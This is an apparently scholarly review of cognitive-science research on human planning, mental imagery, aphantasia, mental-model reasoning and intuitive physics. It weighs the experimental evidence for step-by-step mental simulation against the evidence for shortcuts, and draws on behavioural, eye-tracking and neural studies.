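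It is also unclear how people could know how far ahead to plan before solving the problem. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that players might get a rough impression of the grid first, or start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works. They also found that players preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when these points lay off the shortest path. A player who follows this rule of thumb will avoid many dead ends without foreseeing them, so players may plan less far ahead than they appear to.

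### Searching for a hidden exit

In Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, the player cannot see everything from the start. An exit lies hidden in one of several dark rooms, and the player wants to reach it in as few steps as possible. The planner that fitted best in the first experiment gives each possible next room a cost:

$$C = s + p\,e + \gamma\,(1-p)\,C_{\text{next}}$$

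Here s is the number of steps until the player can see into the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, and e is the average number of further steps to reach the exit if it is there. C_next is the cost of the best choice afterwards. The planner is optimal when γ is 1 and gives less weight to what happens later when γ is lower.

In one maze, two rooms were the same size and each five steps away, but one was compact and the other long. Suppose an exit in the compact room is on average 1.5 steps away once the room is opened, an exit in the long room is 3.5 steps away, and walking between the rooms takes ten steps. An optimal planner is indifferent, because either order takes 12.5 steps on average. A planner with γ at 0.5 prefers the compact room, because it counts about 9.1 steps for starting there and about 9.6 for starting with the long room. About 70 per cent of people started with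 the compact room. One-step rules based on distance or size don't predict this preference either, because the rooms are equal on both.

Across the 40 mazes in that experiment, which 116 people completed, the discounting planner predicted choices far better than the optimal planner but only slightly better than the best one-step rule. Because most of the mazes had only two rooms, Kryven and colleagues designed 23 larger ones in which the one-step rules could not favour any first move, and tested 100 more people. In these mazes, the planning models predicted choices clearly better than the rules did. However, the best-fitting model was a planner that distorts probabilities but has no limit on how far ahead it looks. Discounting is also an imperfect measure of depth, because a person who sees the whole plan but is impatient to find the exit would make the same choices as someone who looks only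 a short way ahead.

The timing of people's moves is more direct evidence of planning. In the second experiment, people whose choices were closer to optimal took longer before their first move and spent less time on later ones, as expected if they had worked out part of the route before setting off.

### A good fit without any search

All these estimates come from fitting models to choices, so they depend on whether something other than search could produce the same choices. Kuperwajs and colleagues showed that it can by training a neural network on moves from nearly 11 million games of four-in-a-row that people played on their phones against a computer. The network assigns each square a probability based on the current board, without building a tree of possible continuations. On new games, its top choice matched the person's move 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for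 the search model.

This doesn't make the network a better theory of the mind, because it learned to imitate millions of human moves. If people chose those moves by searching, it would have learned the results of their searches. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the network to estimate how predictable people are and to find where the search model goes wrong. They found that the model often failed to block an immediate threat because it had dropped the defensive move before exploring it. Correcting this closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network. Even so, the network shows that a good match to people's moves is not enough to establish that people search.

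The same caution applies to the Intuitive Gamer. A player who looks one step ahead and prefers long lines behaves just like one who follows the rule "extend your line or block theirs", which can be followed without imagining a board. The fairness judgments are stronger evidence for simulation, because an empty board has no lines to extend. Collins and colleagues call for more detailed accounts of the process, including of when people do not simulate at all.

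Players in these studies saw most games and grids only once, so their choices can't be explained by cached values or a successor representation, which they had no chance to build up. They must have used the rules to work out something about what their moves would do. That means they used a transition function, whether or not they looked more than one step ahead.

### What would settle the question

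Experimenters could separate search from pattern recognition by training people at four-in-a-row and then changing the winning shape, for example to a two-by-two square. The patterns they had learned would be useless, but any skill at looking ahead should carry over. If trained players still beat beginners, but lost that advantage when they had only a second or two per move, they would probably be looking further ahead than the beginners.

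To measure how far people simulate, experimenters need evidence from the middle of the process. They could take away the practice board, interrupt people while they are judging a new game, and ask them to place the pieces as they are imagining them. If people play games through in their heads, those interrupted later should place more pieces, and those who go on to say that the game favours the first player should usually show the first player winning. If people instead use a rule about the size of the board or who moves first, they should have no particular position to report.

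## Whether mental images and everyday reasoning use models

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether mental images play any part in thinking. An experimenter who interrupts people to ask what they are imagining assumes that images do. Many people would agree, because when someone asks how many windows their home has, they picture the house and count. But people who have no mental images can count their windows too. A related argument is about whether people also use models when they reason from words, as some psychologists think.

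### Turning shapes in the mind

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing depicted ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object in two orientations, and the rest showed an object and its mirror image. The adults pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different" as fast as they could. Mirror images have the same parts, so nobody could answer by spotting a feature that only one object had.

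For matching pairs, response times rose in a nearly straight line with the angle between the two objects. They started at about one second for no difference and reached four to six seconds, depending on the person, at 180 degrees. The average rate was roughly 60 degrees a second, so the time t in seconds for an angle θ in degrees was about

$$t \approx 1 + \frac{\theta}{60}$$

People therefore took about two seconds to compare objects turned 60 degrees apart, and about three seconds when the difference was 120 degrees. Turning an object in depth, like a revolving door, took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page, like a clock hand, although a turn in depth changes the drawing much more. People therefore seem to have compared the solid objects rather than the flat drawings. Knowing the direction of the turn in advance saved them at most 20 per cent of the time, so they probably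 spent most of the time on the turning itself.

The straight-line rise in response time with angle rules out some shortcuts. For example, a computer can rotate a shape by multiplying its coordinates by the sine and cosine of the angle, but this takes as long for 20 degrees as for 180. Other explanations are still possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* describes an eye-tracking study by Just and Carpenter, who argued that larger angles took longer because people looked back and forth between the drawings more often. Cooper and Shepard avoided this problem by showing a single tilted letter, and times still rose with the tilt, though less evenly. In *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation*, people were told to use different strategies, and their average times did not clearly differ. A rise with angle is therefore weak evidence about how someone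 solved the problem. Cooper's later experiment tested people at angles partway through an imagined turn, and it is stronger evidence that they pass through the orientations in between.

The process need not be visual either. People blind from birth show the same effect, presumably because they imagine touching or moving the object.

### Scanning an imagined island

If mental images are like pictures, crossing a greater distance in one should take longer. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, had 11 students learn a map of a fictional island until they could draw its seven landmarks in the right places. The students then closed their eyes, pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. Across the 21 distances between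 landmarks, the time they took had a correlation of 0.97 with distance.

A second group only had to decide, as quickly as possible, whether the named object was on the map. Their response times had almost no relation to distance (a correlation of 0.09). Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance affects response times only when people consult an image. A third group zoomed in on the first landmark until it filled their image, and had to "see" the second before answering. Nobody mentioned a speck or told them to scan, yet their times had a correlation of 0.89 with distance. Zooming in should have made the distances larger and the answers slower, but they were no slower than in the first group.

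Stephen Kosslyn took such results as evidence that mental images are "quasi-pictorial", meaning they represent distances the way seeing a picture does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* reports that most experts probably still accept some version of this view.

Zenon Pylyshyn (2002) argues instead, in *Mental imagery*, that when people imagine something, they use what they tacitly know about how it would look and imitate as much of it as they can, including how long it would take. Someone who imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute, because otherwise they haven't done what they were asked. On this account, their timing reflects what they know about the waltz and isn't evidence about the format of their thoughts. The volunteers only have to know what it is like to look from one place on a map to another; they need not be trying to please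 the experimenter or know anything about psychology.

Pylyshyn proposed testing whether an effect comes from the way the mind is built or from tacit knowledge by changing what people believe or think the task is. Only an effect that comes from tacit knowledge should change as a result. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map on which one light went off as another came on. When people imagined this map, the time they took to "see" the next light was unrelated to its distance from the previous one. In another experiment, people focused on one place on the imagined map, then gave the compass direction to it from a second place. This required them to shift their attention across the map, but distance again made no difference.

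Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge can't explain everything about imagery, and that settling the debate requires knowledge of the brain. Their first point is stronger for rotation than for scanning. Shepard and Metzler told people to be quick and never told them to imagine a turn, so a person who already knew the answer had no reason to wait several seconds to imitate one. For scanning, Pylyshyn's experiments show that people can get from one imagined place to another without crossing the space between, so crossing it seems optional.

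The debate matters less for world models than it seems to, because Pylyshyn's explanation also implies that people have a model of the world. Someone who can imitate the flight of a speck must know how specks move. Pylyshyn does deny that the model is a picture, and that the timing of an imagined event shows how people work out its result.

### People who see no images

About 1 to 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report no or almost no visual images when awake. If people needed images to rotate shapes mentally, those with aphantasia would be bad at it. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, describes an experiment by Pounder and colleagues in which people with aphantasia were as accurate as other people, and their response times rose with the angle of rotation in the same way. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in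 aphantasia*, found the same rise in a large group of people with aphantasia, who were slower than other people but made fewer mistakes.

Physical measurements make it unlikely that people with aphantasia have ordinary mental images and just describe them differently. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils narrow, and when they read a frightening story, they sweat a little. People with aphantasia show neither response, although frightening pictures do make them sweat. Phillips, who has the condition, can imagine sounds perfectly well and can tell by comparison what is missing.

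People with aphantasia might instead solve the problems by another method. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, they tended to use analytic strategies, while the other participants preferred to imagine the object turning. A patient known as MX, who suddenly lost the ability to picture things, said he compared the angles between parts of the objects. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that he was as accurate as ten similar people, but that his response times hardly changed between 40 and 160 degrees. Yet when MX judged tilted letters, his response times rose with the angle as usual, and his brain produced an electrical signal that normally accompanies mental rotation. The same person may therefore use mental rotation in some tasks but not others.

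In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues argue that people with aphantasia form images but are not conscious of them. Phillips objects that unconscious images should still affect the pupils. He thinks people with aphantasia lack images of how things look but can still imagine where things are and how they are arranged. Brain damage can impair either ability while sparing the other. One patient lost the ability to imagine faces and colours but had excellent spatial imagery, and another had good visual imagery but could barely imagine spatial layouts.

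### Separating physics from graphics

Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman offer a more general explanation in *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025). In a video game, one part of the software tracks where objects are and how they move, while another, the renderer, turns this record into coloured pixels. They argue that the mind divides the work in the same way. In their view, imagining a scene begins with representing objects and their locations, and rendering them as a picture is an optional last step.

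Ullman explained the idea in the Harvard Gazette's *Imagination* (2026) by asking readers to imagine a person knocking a ball off a table. Many will place the ball relative to the person but give it no colour, because people leave out such details until they need them. On this account, people with aphantasia still represent the scene but can't turn it into a mental image. When asked to count the windows in their home, they pause and get the answer without seeing anything. Ullman concludes that everyone else relies on the same non-visual scene but wrongly credits the image.

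This fits the rotation results and the idea of a mental physics engine, which doesn't need colours. It also fits an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo that *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes. People with aphantasia compared imagined objects, faces and layouts as accurately as others did, but were slower at everything except layouts. Explaining their accuracy with faces also requires assuming that people can store facts about appearance without picturing them.

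Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, suggest that rendering mental images may still have a use, in helping people to recall and share experiences. They point out that many people with aphantasia remember their own past as a set of facts without reliving it, and respond less to descriptions of other people's misfortunes. The evidence is correlational, and they accept that there are many exceptions, but the suggestion is compatible with a split between physics and graphics.

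Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, object to separating physical simulation from graphics. Balaban and Ullman linked physics to the brain's dorsal visual stream, which guides action, and graphics to the ventral stream, which recognises objects. Luo and colleagues reply that the two streams constantly exchange information, and that experimenters can tell which object someone is seeing from activity in a dorsal area. They think simulation and visual experience draw on the same detailed representation of a scene. On their view, people with aphantasia still have that representation and use it to solve problems, but their brains fail to turn it into a conscious image. They cite a study of 12 people who lost their imagery through brain damage. In every case the damage affected regions connected to an area important for visual imagery, but did not significantly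 affect the frontal areas that might monitor such representations.

The objection weakens the claim about where in the brain the two processes happen more than the claim that there are two. A renderer has to get its information from the physics engine, so it is not surprising that the streams exchange information. Evidence that a dorsal area represents an object's identity also doesn't show that people use the object's appearance to predict how it will move. The patient with good visual but poor spatial imagery is harder for Balaban and Ullman to explain, because a renderer with no scene to draw should produce very little imagery. They could answer that imagining a single face requires hardly any information about a scene. If people with aphantasia succeed mainly by using analytic strategies, their success isn't evidence that their physics engine is intact.

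### Working through a machine part by part

Rotation moves one rigid object, whereas in a machine each part moves the next. In *Mental Animation*, Mary Hegarty (1992) showed people diagrams of pulley systems and asked, for example, whether it was true that a certain pulley turns clockwise when someone pulls the rope. People took longer and made more mistakes when the pulley was further along the chain of causes from the pull. They looked mostly at that pulley and the parts before it in the chain. They also found it harder to reason backwards from a later part's movement to an earlier part's.

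Hegarty concluded that people imagine a machine moving piece by piece, in causal order. They work out that the rope moves left over the first pulley, so the pulley turns anticlockwise, so the rope on its far side goes down, and continue until they reach the part they need. Valerie Sims and Hegarty (1997) later found that remembering a pattern of dots interfered with this reasoning more than remembering letters did, which suggests that the process is spatial and not a recitation of rules.

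Hegarty's results are good evidence that people use a model of the machine, because they know how each part affects the next and combine this knowledge to answer a new question. The results are weaker evidence for simulation in the strict sense. When someone pulls a taut rope, all the pulleys start to turn almost at once, so a person who has imagined the first pulley turning but not yet the third is picturing a state the machine is never in. A physics engine would move every part a little at each step, but Hegarty's volunteers behaved more like people building a construal, who add a part only when their reasoning reaches it.

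People can stop mentally simulating a mechanism once they notice a pattern in how it moves. Daniel Schwartz and John Black (1996) asked people which way the last gear in a row would turn. At first people often traced the turning of each gear with their hands, but many then discovered that with an odd number of gears, the last turns the same way as the first, so they could answer by counting the gears.

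Schwartz and Black (1999) found that imagined movement can give people an answer they can't give when asked directly. For example, two glasses might both be ten centimetres tall and filled to two centimetres below the rim, with one eight centimetres wide and the other four. Water reaches the rim of a tilted glass when the tangent of the angle equals the gap between water and rim divided by half the width, so the wide glass starts to pour at about 27 degrees and the narrow one at 45. Few people can say which pours first. But when they close their eyes and tilt each glass until they imagine the water reaching the rim, nearly all tilt the narrow one further. They must know something about how the water moves that they can't put into words. Pylyshyn could call this tacit knowledge too, but imagining the tilt draws out knowledge that the direct question doesn't.

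### One model for each possibility

People often reason about situations they have only heard or read about. In *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird (1983) proposed that people understand a description by building a model of what it describes, and draw conclusions by inspecting the model. In the theory's developed form, each model represents one possibility, and usually includes only what is true in it.

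Suppose someone says, "There is tea in the pot or coffee in the jug, or both." The listener builds three models:

| Model | In the pot | In the jug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | |
| 2 | | coffee |
| 3 | tea | coffee |

The first model leaves coffee blank rather than representing its absence. The listener then looks and finds no tea, which eliminates models 1 and 3. Only model 2 remains, so there is coffee in the jug. To check this conclusion, the listener looks for a remaining model without coffee and finds none.

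An older theory, mental logic, explains the same inference with a single rule: from "A or B" and "not A", conclude B. Its best-known defenders, including Lance Rips and Martin Braine, hold that people have a set of such rules in their heads, and that problems requiring more steps are harder. In Johnson-Laird's theory, problems requiring more models are harder.

Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird (1989) found problems on which these predictions conflict. In a problem of the same form as theirs, the cup is to the right of the plate, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the fork is in front of the spoon and the knife is in front of the cup. Where is the fork in relation to the knife? Only one layout fits, with the spoon, plate and cup in a row, so the fork is to the left of the knife. Someone using rules needs an extra step to work out that the spoon is to the left of the cup.

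A second version changes two of the statements, so that the plate is to the right of the cup and the knife is in front of the plate. The spoon could then be on either side of the cup, which makes two layouts, but the fork is to the left of the knife in both. A rule theory predicts that this version is easier, because the description already relates the spoon to the plate and no extra step is needed. But people did better on the first version, which has only one layout. Rips objected that the second version includes an irrelevant statement about the cup, which might have distracted people. Walter Schaeken and colleagues later added an irrelevant statement to problems with one layout too, and these were still easier than problems with two.

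### An illusion that the theory predicts

If people represent only what is true, they should make a particular kind of mistake when they need to think about what is false. Yevgeniya Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000) tested this with problems about a hand of cards. In one of them, only one of these three statements is true:

- There is a king in the hand or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen in the hand or an ace, or both.
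- There is a jack in the hand or a ten, or both.

Is it possible that there is an ace in the hand? Nearly everyone says yes. They think about the first statement, build a model with an ace in it, and stop. But an ace would make the second statement true as well, and only one can be true. Going through the cases shows that an ace is impossible:

| The only true statement | What the hand has from these cards |
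|---|---|
| The first | a king |
| The second | a queen |
| The third | a jack, a ten or both |

People who make the same oversight correctly answer yes when asked whether there could be a jack. The theory therefore predicts which questions people will get wrong.

These illusions are a problem for mental logic, because people who apply only valid rules should not nearly all reach the same wrong conclusion. Its defenders can reply that people misread "only one is true". Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found that people made fewer of these mistakes when told to check their answers against that condition. This fits the idea that people neglect what is false, but the reminder would also help someone who had misread the instruction.

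### Reasoning with probabilities

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think both theories are wrong to start from deduction, because people are rarely certain of anything in everyday life. In their account, people treat "if A, then B" as meaning that B is probable given A, and change their minds as they learn more.

In an experiment by Byrne (1989), people read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. 96 per cent concluded that she would study late. When they also read that she will study late if the library stays open, only 38 per cent did. A rule that takes people from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" should work in both cases. On the probabilistic account, the extra sentence makes studying late less likely. On Johnson-Laird's account, it brings to mind a possibility in which she has an essay but the library is closed. Supporters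 of mental logic reply that it makes people doubt the first sentence, so they no longer have a premise for the rule. All three accounts can explain the result, so it does little to decide between them.

Judgments of probability better separate the probabilistic account from Johnson-Laird's theory. Suppose a pack of 100 cards has 10 yellow cards with a circle, 40 yellow cards with a diamond and 50 red cards. How likely is it that if a card is yellow, it has a circle? On the probabilistic account, the answer is the chance of a circle given that the card is yellow, which is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent. In standard logic, and in Johnson-Laird's original theory, only the yellow diamonds make the statement false, so the answer is 60 per cent. Using cards of this kind, Jonathan Evans and colleagues (2003) found that about half of people gave the first kind of answer and hardly any gave the second,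 which favours the probabilistic account. But many of the others gave the share of all cards that are yellow with a circle, which is 10 per cent in this example. Johnson-Laird's theory explains this answer well, because it predicts that the first model people build is of a yellow circle.

The probabilistic account also describes people's conclusions better than it describes how they reach them. Nobody can keep track of the probability of every combination of facts, so people need a method that requires less computation, and considering a few possibilities is a plausible one. Someone who runs a few noisy simulations is doing much the same thing.

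### How these models differ from simulation

Reasoning with Johnson-Laird's models is not simulation by the definition used here, although he often cited Craik and the word "model" suggests that the two meant the same thing. A set of possibilities about tea and coffee contains no transition function, and crossing out a model is a step in the reasoning that doesn't represent any event in the kitchen. Evidence that people reason this way is therefore not evidence that they run events forward in their heads.

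Static models can handle some problems that a physics engine cannot. In Davis and colleagues' example of the lost suitcase, one static model is enough. It places the shirt inside the locked case and leaves the case's location blank.

The theory also allows models that change over time. Sangeet Khemlani, Johnson-Laird and colleagues (2013) asked people how to rearrange the cars of a toy train by moving them on and off a siding. People could work out procedures without touching the train. Each imagined step was an arrangement that the real cars could be in, so this was a simulation in the full sense, though of a few discrete moves rather than smooth motion. People may well use static models to work out what could be the case and changing ones to work out what would happen next.

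### What would settle the question

Repeating Cooper's rotation experiment with people who have aphantasia would be a good test of the split between physics and graphics. If their response times showed the same pattern as those of Cooper's volunteers, they would be passing through the orientations in between without picturing them. If the angle of the test shape made no difference, they would be solving rotation problems in some other way, and their success would no longer support the split.

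Experimenters could interrupt people at an unexpected moment while they work through a pulley system and ask how a particular part moves. If people simulate the whole machine at once, they should be able to answer for early and late parts alike, whereas if they animate one part after another, they should have nothing to report about those they haven't reached.

To test whether people reason by simulating events, experimenters could describe the same set of possibilities both as facts and as the results of a series of events. Making the series longer without adding possibilities should slow people down only if they are simulating the events.

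## Signs of step-by-step simulation in physical prediction

Someone who predicts that a pile of blocks will fall to the left may have imagined the fall moment by moment or only noticed that the pile leans that way. Battaglia and colleagues' tower experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compared only people's final answers with those of a physics engine. To find out whether people imagine the intermediate states, researchers have timed their answers, tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity.

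### Timing and eye movements

If people run an event forward in their minds, a longer event should take longer to predict. In 2019, Aarit Ahuja and David Sheinberg showed people a ball above an array of obstacles and asked where it would fall. The path the ball would take predicted well how long people needed and how often they were right. While people were deciding, their eyes also moved to much the same places, with much the same timing, as when they watched the ball actually fall.

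The response times alone are weak evidence of simulation, because a long path usually has more bounces and is harder to work out by any method. The eye movements are harder to explain without some kind of simulation, since a person applying a rule to the whole layout would have no reason to trace the ball's path. The eye movements also fit Chen and colleagues' finding that people remember the obstacles an imagined ball would hit. But people may move from one obstacle to the next by reasoning that the ball will roll off this one to the right and land on that one. This would be a simulation with a few large steps rather than the hundreds of tiny ones a physics engine takes.

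### The path a ball would have taken

Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues looked for simulation of events that never happen. In their clips, ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. According to their counterfactual simulation model, people decide whether A caused the outcome by mentally removing A and simulating what B would have done. In the simplest version, the strength of the judgment is

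$$\text{cause}(A) = P(\text{outcome}' \neq \text{outcome} \mid A \text{ removed})$$

The outcome is what actually happened, and outcome′ is what happens in the simulated scene without A. The answer is a probability because people can't be sure what path B would have taken without A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B goes through the gate after the collision but misses it in nine out of ten simulations without A. The model gives 0.9, and people should agree strongly that A caused B to go through. If B misses in only two of the ten, the model gives 0.2.

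According to a rival theory, people judge causes only by what actually happened, such as whether ball A touched ball B and passed on its motion. To test this, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) made pairs of clips in which the balls moved identically, but removing A would have led to a different outcome for B in each clip, for example because a brick stood in B's way in only one. People's causal judgments differed sharply within these pairs, so the judgments cannot have depended only on how the balls actually moved.

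In an earlier experiment, published in 2017, the same group tracked people's eye movements. People who had to judge whether A caused B to go through the gate, or prevented it, looked along the path B would have taken without A. People who only had to judge where B ended up seldom did. The question about causes didn't mention this path, so these eye movements are better evidence of spontaneous simulation than Cooper's rotation experiment, in which volunteers were told to imagine a rotation.

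The experiments are strong evidence that people use a world model, because people cannot observe what would have happened. They are weaker evidence that people simulate the motion step by step, because a ball that nothing hits rolls in a straight line, and a person can extend that line to the gate without imagining the ball at each point along it.

### Reading stability from an object's shape

For some physical judgments, geometry gives the answer directly. Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, showed adults and children aged five to seven a tilted object at the edge of a table and asked whether it would fall to the ground or back onto the table. The answer depends on whether the object's centre of mass has passed beyond the edge on which it is balancing. For a symmetrical object with a base of width b and a centre of mass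 at height h, this happens at a tilt of

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{b}{2h}\right)$$

An object with a base 10 centimetres wide tips over at about 27 degrees if its centre of mass is 10 centimetres up, and at about 14 degrees if its centre of mass is 20 centimetres up. A person with a rough sense of where an object's middle is could judge the tipping angle without imagining any movement.

Liu and colleagues used pairs of objects to find out which features people rely on. For two objects that differed in height but should tip at the same angle, the tipping angles implied by adults' answers differed by only 0.9 degrees, which could be due to chance. For two objects of the same height that should tip at angles 8.5 degrees apart, the angles implied by adults' answers differed by 3.8 degrees. Children did not distinguish the second pair, perhaps because they judge the centre of mass less precisely.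 Together, models that used only the objects' geometry accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in adults' answers across objects and tilts.

This shows that geometry is enough to do the task, but not that people do it without simulating. A physics engine's answers would also depend on the centre of mass, so both accounts predict much the same judgments. The response times are more useful, because people took no longer when the distance was longer, which counts against their simulating the whole fall. They did take longer as the angular distance grew. Liu and colleagues accept that people might simulate just the first part of the fall, although some angles may just be harder to judge.

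They limit their claim to simple events and accept that people simulate in some other tasks. Their example is a row of gears, where people take longer to respond when there are more gears, although someone who just counted the gears would also take longer.

The geometric method extends to a simple stack of blocks. The stack stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the block below. But this calculation doesn't answer the other questions in the tower experiments, such as which way the blocks will scatter.

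### A shared ability across physical tasks

Mitko and Fischer found that spatial skill and memory don't fully explain how well people predict falling towers. But they also found no clear relation between people's scores on the towers and their scores on either of two tests of working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind for a short time. This is awkward for the simulation view. The towers had between 11 and 21 blocks, far more than anyone can track individually. Mitko and Fischer suggest that people may judge a tower as a whole or attend to a few crucial blocks, and they concede that judging towers may involve less simulation than other physical predictions do. Much of the evidence for a mental physics engine comes from tower judgments, yet they may be among the worst tasks for detecting step-by-step simulation.

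Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues extended the comparison to five tasks in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023). Seventy-one people predicted how towers would fall, followed a disc that vanished as it bounced, and judged which of two colliding bowling balls was heavier. They also judged a canister's weight by watching someone lift it, and predicted whether a ball rolling down a ramp would knock an object off a platform.

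People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Mitko and colleagues used half of each person's answers to calculate a single score for physical ability, then used it to predict the other half. The score accounted for 21 to 47 per cent of the variation in each task. It predicted people's results on a task about as well as their other answers on that task did, except for the bowling balls. Mitko and colleagues attribute the exception to a known bias, which varies from person to person, towards judging the incoming ball heavier.

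They then cut the five tasks down to a 20-minute test. In 80 people, scores on the two halves of the test correlated at about 0.59, which fell only to about 0.52 after controlling for mental rotation and spatial working memory. In a further 219 people, test scores predicted performance on a new task, judging from photographs whether household objects on a ramp would stay put. The correlation was about 0.34, or 0.25 after controlling for mental rotation and memory for faces.

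These results are hard to explain if people learn a separate set of cues for each kind of scene, because the tasks looked different and required different judgments. But the results don't show that the shared ability is simulation. Mitko and colleagues say it may also include rules, as long as the rules describe how objects behave in general, not just in one setting.

### Brain regions that respond to physics

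In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) scanned 12 people as they watched videos of unstable block towers. Sometimes people judged where the blocks would land, and sometimes whether there were more blue or yellow ones. Both questions used the same videos and were about equally hard. Eleven regions, in the frontal and parietal lobes, responded at least twice as strongly during the question about falling.

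That question also required people to imagine the future and attend to where each block was. In a second experiment, Fischer and colleagues therefore used the same task for two kinds of movement. People watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or moved as if interacting socially. After eight seconds one dot vanished, and people had to work out where it would be two seconds later. Five of the 11 regions responded more to the billiard-like movement, so prediction in general can't fully explain their activity.

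The brain regions most active during physical tasks overlap with a network that is active during many demanding tasks, especially the parts involved in planning actions and using tools. According to *Shared Neural Regions for Physical Reasoning and Working Memory*, these regions also respond more to hard than to easy tests of spatial memory, and their activity predicts how well people do on those tests. But Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025), in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, scanned 20 people and concluded that the physical reasoning network is distinct from the general one. The overlap with action planning may arise because, as Fischer and Mahon (2022) propose, these regions predict how a person's own actions will change things, which would require physical reasoning anyway.

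A brain region can respond during physical tasks without containing a model of physics. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* (Pramod, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) therefore looked for information about stability in the physics regions. Thirteen participants saw photographs of objects or people in stable or unstable positions, and only had to notice when a photograph repeated. In the physics regions, the pattern of activity for unstable objects was more similar to the pattern for unstable people than to the pattern for stable people. The similarity did not extend to people in danger from animals, so it was not a general response to risk.

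Brain areas that recognise objects distinguished stable from unstable scenes within one kind of photograph, but not across kinds. ResNet-50, a neural network trained to recognise objects, had the same limitation. A simple classifier using its output was right for 75 per cent of the photographs of objects and 71 per cent of those of people, but did little better than chance when trained on one kind and tested on the other. Liu and colleagues had found that ResNet-50 matched people's judgments of tilted objects well, but their classifier had been trained on very similar objects. A visual shortcut that works for one kind of scene can evidently fail for another, which is a problem for the view that shortcuts explain human judgments in general.

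The physics regions were also more active for unstable scenes than for stable ones, as expected if unstable scenes require more simulation. Pramod and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of simulation. Visual interest doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the dangerous animals were also more interesting to look at and produced no such difference.

### Signals of what will happen next

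The same group then looked for signs of the future event itself. Pramod, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2024), in *Unlike Brains, Pre-trained CNNs do not Encode Current or Predicted Object Contact*, used clips in which an object rolls or flies towards another. Some clips stop before it arrives, so the viewer sees only that a collision is coming. Kanwisher (2025), in *Keynote Lecture*, reports that patterns of brain activity recorded while people watched collisions can be used to identify collisions they only expected. Two neural networks, one trained on images and the other on videos, could not do this. Their accuracies were 51 and 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

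Scanners are too slow to show when such a signal arises. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded directly from neurons in a paralysed man who already had electrodes in his superior parietal lobule, part of the physics network. He watched clips in which a cylinder rolled towards a bowl or a cube flew towards a mug, and either hit or missed. The neurons fired more before hits than before misses, starting about 400 milliseconds before contact. A decoder trained to tell hits from misses with the rolling cylinders could also predict hits by the flying cubes, from 300 milliseconds before contact.

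These neurons clearly carry information about the near future, at least in one person. But an object's speed and direction are enough to tell whether it is about to hit something, so the brain could predict a collision directly from these. Bougou and colleagues leave open whether the brain makes the prediction step by step.

Some evidence suggests that the brain recreates the event in more detail. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* describes studies in which activity in early visual areas was similar when people inferred a physical event and when they saw one. The division between recognising objects and predicting their behaviour may be less sharp than the scans suggest. In *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, Pramod and Kanwisher (2026) describe work by SP Arun in which neurons in an object-recognition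 area of monkeys' brains began to reflect objects' mass after the monkeys had handled them. They also list as an open question whether people need the physics network to reason about physics.

### Following a ball behind a screen

*Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025) reports the most direct search for intermediate states. Monkeys played a version of the video game Pong, moving a paddle up and down to intercept a ball crossing the screen. Partway across, the ball went behind a large rectangle that hid the rest of its path. On some trials it also bounced off the top or bottom wall. The monkeys did as well with new starting positions and speeds as with practised ones, so they had not just memorised a response to each path.

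The researchers recorded from 1,889 neurons in a frontal area involved in timing while two monkeys played the game with 79 different ball paths. They found a single formula that estimated the ball's position at each moment from the neurons' activity, whether the ball was visible or hidden and whether or not it bounced. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the ball's true horizontal position and 0.83 with its true vertical position.

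The vertical result is more informative because the ball moves steadily across the screen, so its horizontal position could be estimated from neurons that only tracked elapsed time. The estimates still had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the ball's position after Rajalingham and colleagues allowed for elapsed time, eye movements and hand movements. They allowed for movements because the monkeys' eyes and hands tended to follow the ball, and the neurons might have been controlling them.

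They also trained 192 small neural networks to play the game. Some only had to intercept the ball, while others also had to report its position, in some cases even while it was hidden. The more accurately a network's activity tracked the hidden ball, the more closely that activity resembled the monkeys', and tracking accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance. The networks trained to track the hidden ball were slightly worse at intercepting it, so skill at the game doesn't explain the result.

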